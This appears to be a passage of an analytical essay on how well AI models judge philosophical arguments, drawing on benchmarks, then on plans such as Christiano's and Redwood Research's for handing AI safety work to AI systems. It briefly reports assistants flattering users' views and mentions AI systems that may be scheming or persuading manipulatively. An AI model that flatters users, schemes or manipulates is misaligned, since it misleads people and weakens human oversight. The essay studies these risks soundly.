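Two philosophers can disagree about utilitarianism and still agree that a particular objection to it is good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, relied on such agreement to test models on questions nobody can settle. They collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the position and how successfully it attacked that target.

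One of the positions is a supposed proof that moral conclusions can follow from plain facts. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone with no moral views could accept it. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

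Three human raters gave the bad critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent, in a fluent assessment that went through every quality in order. This was one of the model's largest mistakes, but Cooper and colleagues say it was fairly typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing models worked examples first prevented some of these failures.

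The ratings seem to reflect more than personal taste. Six people rated all or part of a set of 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. Raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. One of the three remaining disagreements was about whether an example was intuitively convincing, and more discussion may never resolve that kind of disagreement.

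To compare models, Cooper and colleagues looked at pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that preferred the critique Cooper had rated lower got a penalty equal to the difference between Cooper's two scores. The average penalty was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.146 for a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and 0.080 for GPT-5, released a year later. Models that were better at other tasks were generally better at this one too.

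That is good evidence for Zhu's view, though GPT-5 did not yet match people. On critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, GPT-5's scores on a measure combining most of the ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.208, compared with 0.139 for Oesterheld's.

Another result favours Dai. Models can often solve harder mathematical problems by reasoning at length before they answer, but this made little difference to how well they judged critiques. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's penalty from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes could be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. So general progress seems to have improved philosophical judgment, but perhaps not through the training that most improved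 mathematical ability.

A model could also do fairly well on the test by recognising the style of the critiques, because the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong and those written by models were more often weak. Since Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, a model could share Cooper's blind spots and still get a perfect score.

Less formal opinions of AI philosophy vary widely. Bentham's Bulldog places current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's case against AI-written papers. A commenter questioned the claim that human experts think differently from, and better than, language models.

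### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory has some questions with clear answers and others that divide the experts. In Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor offers you two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth

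0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

on average, and taking both is worth

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So you should take one box. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way.

Oesterheld and other researchers published a set of questions about problems like this in 2024. Some had answers that both camps accept, such as what a given theory recommends, and others were about which choice the model favoured. Models that did better on the settled questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the disputed ones.

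If evidential decision theory is correct, this is a sign that general ability leads to philosophical truth, but if causal decision theory is correct, better models are more consistently wrong. The models may also have picked up the preference from their training data, since the people who write most about AI and decision theory online often favour taking one box. The result therefore shows that models can learn the theories, but not that they can work out which one is correct.

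### Moral reasoning and moral advice

Moral reasoning raises the same difficulty. *MoReBench* (2025) tests it with 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, such as noticing who would be affected or explaining how two considerations interact. An AI judge then checked which criteria each of 14 models met in the reasoning it produced before answering.

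The models met between 72% and 86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but only 27% to 65% of those for weighing considerations logically. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for logic, although it is known for doing well in mathematics and coding competitions. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, it missed that students who relied on the tutor might think less for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament. Across models, scores had almost no correlation with results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge (−0.245 to 0.216).

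This seems to support Dai, but it is weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues' results. With only 14 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It also rewarded models for writing down more considerations, which helped some small models beat larger ones from the same company. After a correction for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families with more than one size. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the judge wasn't always grading the same kind of text.

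To check that the criteria didn't favour one side of a dilemma, the researchers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite choices. The two groups of arguments got nearly identical average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. Scoring both sides about equally makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it means a model could score highly while consistently recommending the wrong choice.

Published dilemmas may also be too easy, because their authors have already picked out the facts that matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with members of the public on 12 published dilemmas, then on 12 new ones that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. Nearly 600 people judged the answers in each experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated chance of about 53% of beating a member of the public at identifying what mattered in the published cases, and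 about 41% in the new ones. Two other models also did significantly worse than people on the new cases.

The second experiment included professional philosophers, and the judges didn't rate them above the public on any measure. Perhaps philosophers are no better at everyday moral problems, or perhaps ordinary judges can't recognise what philosophers do better. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each case but used the first answer from each model. The models are now old, and newer ones may be much better, but the same doubt about the judges would apply to their ratings of newer models.

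Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, made a more demanding comparison, between GPT-4's advice and that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column, and gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a guide to style. People who didn't know the source found GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's in 57% of choices. A small panel of academics and clergy preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, which could easily have been chance.

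In a larger experiment, 73% of choices favoured a human adviser when people hadn't seen any advice. This fell to 53% when they read both replies and knew who had written them, and to 46% when they didn't know. So an old model could write ethical advice that people found about as useful as an expert's. But the column covers problems that may have several reasonable answers, and useful advice isn't always correct. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes giving a morally appropriate answer from having the competence that such an answer would suggest in a person.

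### Changing the wording or the user's opinion

A competent reasoner should give the same verdict on a case however it is worded. Researchers can check this without knowing which verdict is right, which partly avoids the grading problem. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so a model might say no both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain. The people in the study didn't have this bias, and the researchers traced it to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

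A model's verdict also shouldn't depend on what the user hopes to hear. A 2023 study of five AI assistants found that they gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. Those assistants are long out of date, and developers have worked on the problem since. But the cause they were trying to remove, training on human approval, also makes philosophy hard to grade. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a model that always judged that insects don't matter would pass every test of this kind even if they matter a great deal.

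In a small demonstration from 2026, a forum writer asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason its way to a moral view. The model had to build the strongest case that some things really matter and the strongest case that value is a human invention, compare them, and write instructions for a model that would act on the conclusion. It concluded that suffering is really bad because of what it is like to experience it, but that people's moral intuitions are unreliable. It also argued that this view was safer to act on, because ignoring real suffering would do great harm, while caring about suffering would do little harm if nothing really mattered.

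The model found some weaknesses in its own argument, such as the possibility that suffering is bad for the person who suffers but gives no one else a reason to prevent it. It was less careful about the downside of protecting insects. If they feel nothing, protecting them could use up resources that people need, so the safety argument gives little help in deciding how much to do for them.

The demonstration shows that a model can set out a familiar debate and criticise its own side. It gives little evidence that the model discovered anything, because the model had presumably read a great deal of moral philosophy and the prompt told it to act as an almost omniscient observer. The writer got a similar answer from a version of another Claude model without its usual restrictions, and concluded that safety training was probably not the cause. But both models had learned from human writing, which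 commonly starts from the view that suffering is bad. One option in the writer's proposal is to train a model on text without ethical philosophy and then ask it the same questions, which would be a much better test.

### Does philosophy lag behind science?

Dai worries that AI systems will become much better at science and technology than at philosophy. Forethought asked him in an interview whether the wisdom of leading AI systems, meaning their philosophical and strategic competence, would inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. He argues that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two don't seem to use the same methods, so he would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for both.

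*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* answers this with Williamson's view that philosophy is itself a science. He thinks that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it too advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. An earlier version of the argument includes the caveat that even a small difference in speed could matter if AI progress became very fast. If AI systems made 100 years of scientific progress and 80 years of philosophical progress in a single year, philosophy would fall 20 years behind. At today's speeds, the same ratio would put it only about ten weeks behind after a year.

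Dai challenged Williamson's supporters to produce something like Solomonoff induction for philosophy. Mathematics and natural science have imperfect formal accounts of ideal reasoning, but philosophy has nothing comparable. The post's author replied that Williamson usually argues that such differences between philosophy and science are either unimportant or based on a false picture of one or the other, but didn't think Williamson had addressed this one.

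Another commenter thought the label "science" was irrelevant, and showed that most of Williamson's claims still sound plausible with "religion" in place of "philosophy". The commenter argued that what matters for AI is whether mistakes have consequences. A system that decides that 2 + 2 = 5 won't accomplish much, but one that adopts a terrible moral view may meet no resistance except from people, and none once people have lost power. This is the strongest practical argument for a lag, because developers can use failures in science as training data but may never notice failures in ethics.

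Someone else replied that checking an answer is normally much easier than finding it, so people could still learn from AI systems that were better philosophers than they are. But some answers are about as hard to check as to find. To confirm that a chess move is the best one, for example, a player may have to consider everything the opponent could do in response. Philosophical arguments may be just as hard to check, since an objection nobody has thought of yet could defeat them.

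Demand might still close the gap. Companies currently have stronger incentives to automate science, but they would have a reason to invest in philosophy if unsolved philosophical problems began to delay other work. Philosophy Now's *News* (2026) reports a "jobs bonanza" as AI companies recruit philosophers. This should help with problems that companies can see, such as a model that gives confused moral advice. It may do less for problems that neither companies nor customers recognise, since customers who can't tell good philosophy from persuasive philosophy will pay for either.

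The measurements suggest that models' philosophical skill lagged somewhat behind their mathematical skill in 2025. Models excelled in mathematics competitions but still misjudged philosophical arguments that human raters found easy. But the two fields have no common unit for comparing progress, and nobody has repeated the same philosophical tests on newer models often enough to show whether the gap is growing.

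### Tests that could favour either side

Optimists would have a stronger case if models kept improving at judging arguments when the critiques were new, the raters came from rival schools and the models could not rely on writing style. The case would be stronger still if a model found an important objection that experts had missed and philosophers on both sides accepted it. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before 1963 and see whether it produced Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Success would show that models can find at least some philosophical results that people later recognised, instead of repeating what they had read.

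Results would favour the pessimists if models kept advancing in science while their philosophical judgment stopped improving, or if stronger models still changed their verdicts with the wording of the question or to suit the user. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and ask models to defend the arguments to experts. If experts missed more of the errors as the models improved, higher ratings from experts would no longer be good evidence of better philosophy. However, this test can include only errors that someone already knows how to plant.

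The *AI Philosophy Competition* will provide a different kind of evidence. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI, with reports on how they produced them. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. One commenter predicted that the winning methods would mostly fix faults that AI companies will soon remove anyway. Entrants could guide the AI and choose which essays to submit, so an excellent winning essay might owe a lot to human taste. Optimists would find it harder to explain why even the best essays were poor, although the $3,000 first prize may not have attracted everyone who could have done well.

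## Can the philosophy wait until capable AI exists?

Nobody can yet tell whether AI systems are learning to do philosophy well, so it would be convenient if people could leave the hardest questions until later, and Christiano's plan depends on their being able to. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the aim is an assistant that can compete with any other AI system and tries only to help its operators. Christiano expects it to help people who are trying to make centuries of philosophical progress, specify human values, or prevent wars and dictatorships, but not to do any of this by itself.

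### A treaty first, then the philosophy

The FAQ gives an example of how this might happen. Two countries are racing to build advanced AI. Both know that it could kill everyone, but neither wants to limit the power of its own systems. They use Christiano's method, so their AI systems stay under control and help them negotiate an international treaty. In the peaceful period that follows, people solve foundational problems like those on MIRI's agenda. No one builds a self-improving AI system until after this work, when they can prove that it is safe.

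In a worse version, the countries go to war, and the side with the more powerful AI wins and sets up a world government. Zhu still counts this as better than extinction, because people remain in charge. He accepts that they might live under a dictatorship, or be such poor philosophers that they waste most of what the future could offer. He considers these risks extremely important but separate from the problem of controlling powerful AI, and thinks policy and social influence may be better ways to address them.

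That is a reasonable way to limit a research project, but the scenario works only if nobody makes a permanent mistake before the peace begins. The treaty could be such a mistake. Two governments might use it to divide up the resources of space, or to fix permanently which beings have rights, long before anyone knew whether this was wise, and AI assistants that did what their operators wanted would help draft the terms.

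Christiano also makes a more general proposal in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. AI systems would compete on people's behalf by gathering money, security and other resources that are useful for almost any goal. Meanwhile, the people would think about what they wanted. If the systems protected people well enough from propaganda and other pressure, people's conclusions wouldn't depend much on who was winning the competition.

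Competition sometimes forces people to give up their mistakes. One worry is that a group that could live comfortably on its own resources forever might adopt a foolish ideology and never have to abandon it. According to a reply in the comments on Christiano's proposal, there is little evidence that such permanent backsliding would be widespread. But no society has ever been as well protected as the proposal requires, so we can't learn much from history about how such a society would behave.

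### Decisions that nobody can undo

Pessimists reply that people will have to make some important decisions before they have had time to think. In the comments on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai points out that people can probably recover from bad economic policies but not from making bad values permanent. If that becomes possible, many may do it to show loyalty to their religion or ideology. He also expects technology to keep advancing faster than philosophy, so that people have to decide how to use inventions they aren't wise enough to handle.

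Competition makes it harder to wait. Suppose a decision is worth 100 if people get it right and nothing if they get it wrong. They have a 60% chance of getting it right today and a 90% chance after a century of thought. If they can wait safely, they should, because waiting is worth 90 and deciding now is worth 60. But suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a rival will make the decision first, and rivals get it right only 20% of the time. The chance of getting through the century without this happening is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so waiting is worth

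0.37 × 90 + 0.63 × 20 ≈ 46

and it is better to decide now. Each side may reason this way even if everyone would be better off waiting. Christiano's treaty would solve this problem, but only after the countries had agreed to it.

In 2025, one researcher listed topics that people may need to think about before they leave the rest to AI. Our views on these topics help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but no objective test can show which view is right. The topics include what makes a belief rational, how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of, and what to do when unsure which theory of ethics or decision-making is correct.

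Many of the researcher's examples involve acausal trade, a form of cooperation between agents that can't communicate, perhaps because they live in distant parts of the universe. Each does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same. Whether this makes sense depends on disputed questions in decision theory. An agent may also have to commit in advance. For example, an AI system might commit to doing whatever the wisest version of its present self would have chosen, and define wisdom as reasoning well with probabilities. If it later decided that probabilities were the wrong way to think about uncertainty, it would still be bound by the old definition.

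Many of these decisions aren't urgent, but giving AI systems as long as they need to study the questions may not be enough. The systems would begin with attitudes picked up in training, and these would influence how they designed their successors. A system could do well on everything people can test, and have no wish to seize power, but still start from views that people would reject after more thought.

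This is a good reason to study the questions early, but it doesn't show that anyone has to answer them early. In the example about probabilities, the system only had to avoid making the commitment. The researcher also left open how much work people should do in advance.

### Weak and strong competence

How long the philosophy can wait also depends on how much of it AI systems need at each stage. In an online discussion about the cost of making AI safe, one participant distinguished two levels of philosophical competence. Weak competence is the ability to reason well about complex questions whose answers are factual but can't be tested in practice. Strong competence covers every philosophical question, including those in metaethics, where there may be no factual evidence.

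The participant expected AI systems to develop weak competence before they became vastly superhuman. Weak competence is useful for many tasks, and developers can select for it much as in Shulman's proposal, by seeing which training methods work best on problems whose answers they know. The participant made no such prediction about strong competence.

Weak competence might be enough to design the next generation of AI safely. The designer has to ask whether a new system would do something that its operators would consider terrible if they were informed. The participant considered this a factual question, though people can't test it directly. But weak competence wouldn't be enough to design a system that could safely make the final decisions about everything.

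Another participant objected that high-energy physics seems to fit the definition too, and that a system could be superhuman at physics but still have a poor idea of what people would regard as terrible. The reply was that a system which did well in several such fields without training in them would probably be good at this kind of reasoning in general. That is plausible, but calling the designer's question factual has a more serious problem. If people's sympathy for insects depends on which arguments they hear first, informed versions of the same person could disagree. Somebody has to choose between them, and that choice may require strong competence.

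The distinction between weak and strong competence still helps with timing. AI systems need weak competence by the time they design their own successors. Whoever makes permanent decisions that depend on ethics, whether people or AI, needs strong competence first. Christiano's order therefore works if people can put off those decisions until then.

### Handing the research to AI systems

People can't review every AI decision indefinitely, because some will be too hard for them to understand. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument no person can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things AI could do for them. If the argument were about ethics,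 they might approve it and never learn whether it was right.

The most detailed recent plan for handing over such decisions is *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Under this plan, AI systems would do nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing outside dangers and deciding on strategy. People would keep control of longer-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. People would hand over the work when AI systems were only slightly more capable than the job required, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming.

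The plan depends on something like Christiano's basin of corrigibility, but with wisdom added. The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect if they were good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned. The post's author is fairly confident that such a basin exists, and thinks the systems would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks if they had a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers. But this estimate also assumes a good start, and the post mostly leaves the problem of scheming to other work.

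The author suggests aiming for the judgment of the best human experts. These experts disagree strongly about AI, but the author thinks the judgment of several of them, including Rohin Shah and MIRI's Nate Soares, would be good enough. Mistakes within the range of these experts' views might make the work several times slower without ruining it. Developers could also combine different experts' ways of reasoning, in case one is badly wrong.

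In the comments on *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Dai replied that the experts don't combine their views themselves. Some help AI companies and others try to stop them, and each acts on their own judgment without giving much weight to their peers' views. Dai argued that they would combine their views if they thought it was a good idea. A combination of experts might also inherit any bias they share. The post's author had already allowed for such biases and still thought the experts' judgment would probably be good enough, but agreed that companies may prefer AI systems that reason the way the company does.

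Dai's evidence about the experts isn't conclusive, since people often fail to follow methods they know are better. But the companies' preferences could cause trouble. Redwood Research points out that an AI system with good judgment might conclude that its developer is being reckless, which would give the developer a reason to train this out.

Developers would also need to know whether the systems were ready. One suggestion is to test whether they can reproduce philosophical research that MIRI and others never published, which they can't have learned from their training data. Another is to train systems with better and worse human oversight and measure how much the quality of oversight affects their behaviour on harder tasks.

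Developers could also do a long trial run. Suppose they plan to let the systems work for ten weeks at 50 times human speed, which is nearly ten years of human work. A two-week trial would produce about two years of work. But checking difficult conceptual research may take people nearly as long as doing it, so they might need years to grade the trial, and they might still disagree. The author regards this grading problem as the main difficulty.

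### Pausing, and doing more now

Dai would prefer to pause AI development and meanwhile find ways to make people more intelligent. Someone else thought a pause might do ten times as much good later, once AI could help with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could give people practice at pausing and time to make the next AI systems better at philosophy, which would make a later pause more useful. He agreed that if the world could manage only one short pause, it wasn't clear when to have it.

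The best time to pause depends largely on how AI affects the speed of philosophy. If AI systems make philosophical work three times as fast, a one-year pause with their help would produce as much of it as a three-year pause without them, so it makes sense to wait for them. Dai fears that they could slow philosophy down by producing persuasive bad arguments and encouraging people's own bad ideas. In that case, it would be better to pause before they arrive. Like Bentham's Bulldog, he also sees some hope because philosophy doesn't have to wait for experiments. The evidence that philosophical skill lags behind mathematical skill is limited, so it doesn't settle when to pause.

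According to a Redwood Research post, the answer depends on how much delay is politically possible. With decades available, Redwood would spend much of that time on an immediate pause, but with only a little, it would save most of it for the most capable systems that people could still use with some safety. This seems sensible, although it assumes that those systems would help with the philosophy.

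AI systems might recommend a pause themselves. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Dai's suggestion that systems with good strategic judgment might see that they aren't ready to build their successors safely, and help people stop. Developers could prevent this by training such concerns out of them. The systems might also tell users what they want to hear, or different groups might listen to different systems and keep racing.

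One commenter added that today's systems need much more data than people do, which may be why they lag in fields where data is scarce. Reducing their need for data could give them better judgment, but it could also make them much more capable at everything else before people are ready.

People could also work harder on AI's philosophical ability without stopping AI development. Dai's essay compares this with the trouble image generators had in drawing hands, which often had four or six fingers. Good examples were scarce in the training data, as they are in philosophy. Hands are the easier problem because anyone can recognise a bad one and developers can always photograph more good ones, and neither advantage exists in philosophy. Dai imagined a saner world in which many philosophers worked with AI researchers on the problem and large prizes encouraged others to join them. The AI Philosophy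 Competition is a very small step in that direction.

A commenter thought the problem was less pressing, because people wouldn't willingly hand power to AI systems they knew were bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't use a system that was bad at mathematics to do mathematics. But people would have to know that the systems were bad, and Dai worries that the systems will improve just enough to be convincing.

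Another reply was that people only need to avoid losing power to AI, since they could then produce as much good philosophy as they wanted later. This is essentially Christiano's position, and it is the best argument for concentrating on control first. The argument doesn't address the possibility that people will stay in power and use that power to make their mistakes permanent.

### If there is little time

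Redwood Research focuses on a hurried handover because developers may have little time to prepare. It expects testing the systems to be "a huge mess" if developers have to do it all in a few months. Much of the work depends on human judgment, and AI can't easily speed up that work until the AI is good enough to trust. Testing would be much easier if slower progress or an agreed pause gave developers a few years.

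A commenter asked why people couldn't do much of this in advance, for example by carefully building test sets for the models that score answers in training. Such preparation would be worthwhile even if Dai is right that nobody will solve metaphilosophy before human-level AI arrives. People could also decide early which commitments AI systems should never make on anyone's behalf.

Even with good tests, it would be hard to leave questions about values to people and give the rest to AI, as one of the Redwood plan's examples shows. Suppose people ask an AI system to persuade a government to take the dangers of AI more seriously. A rival company's system is already lobbying the same government with superhuman skill, and the first system believes that the other is scheming against humanity. Lobbying is part of the work that people would hand over, but the first system has to decide how persuasive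 it may be, and that depends on where persuasion becomes manipulation. This is a question about values, and the system would need an answer long before any treaty gave people time to work one out.
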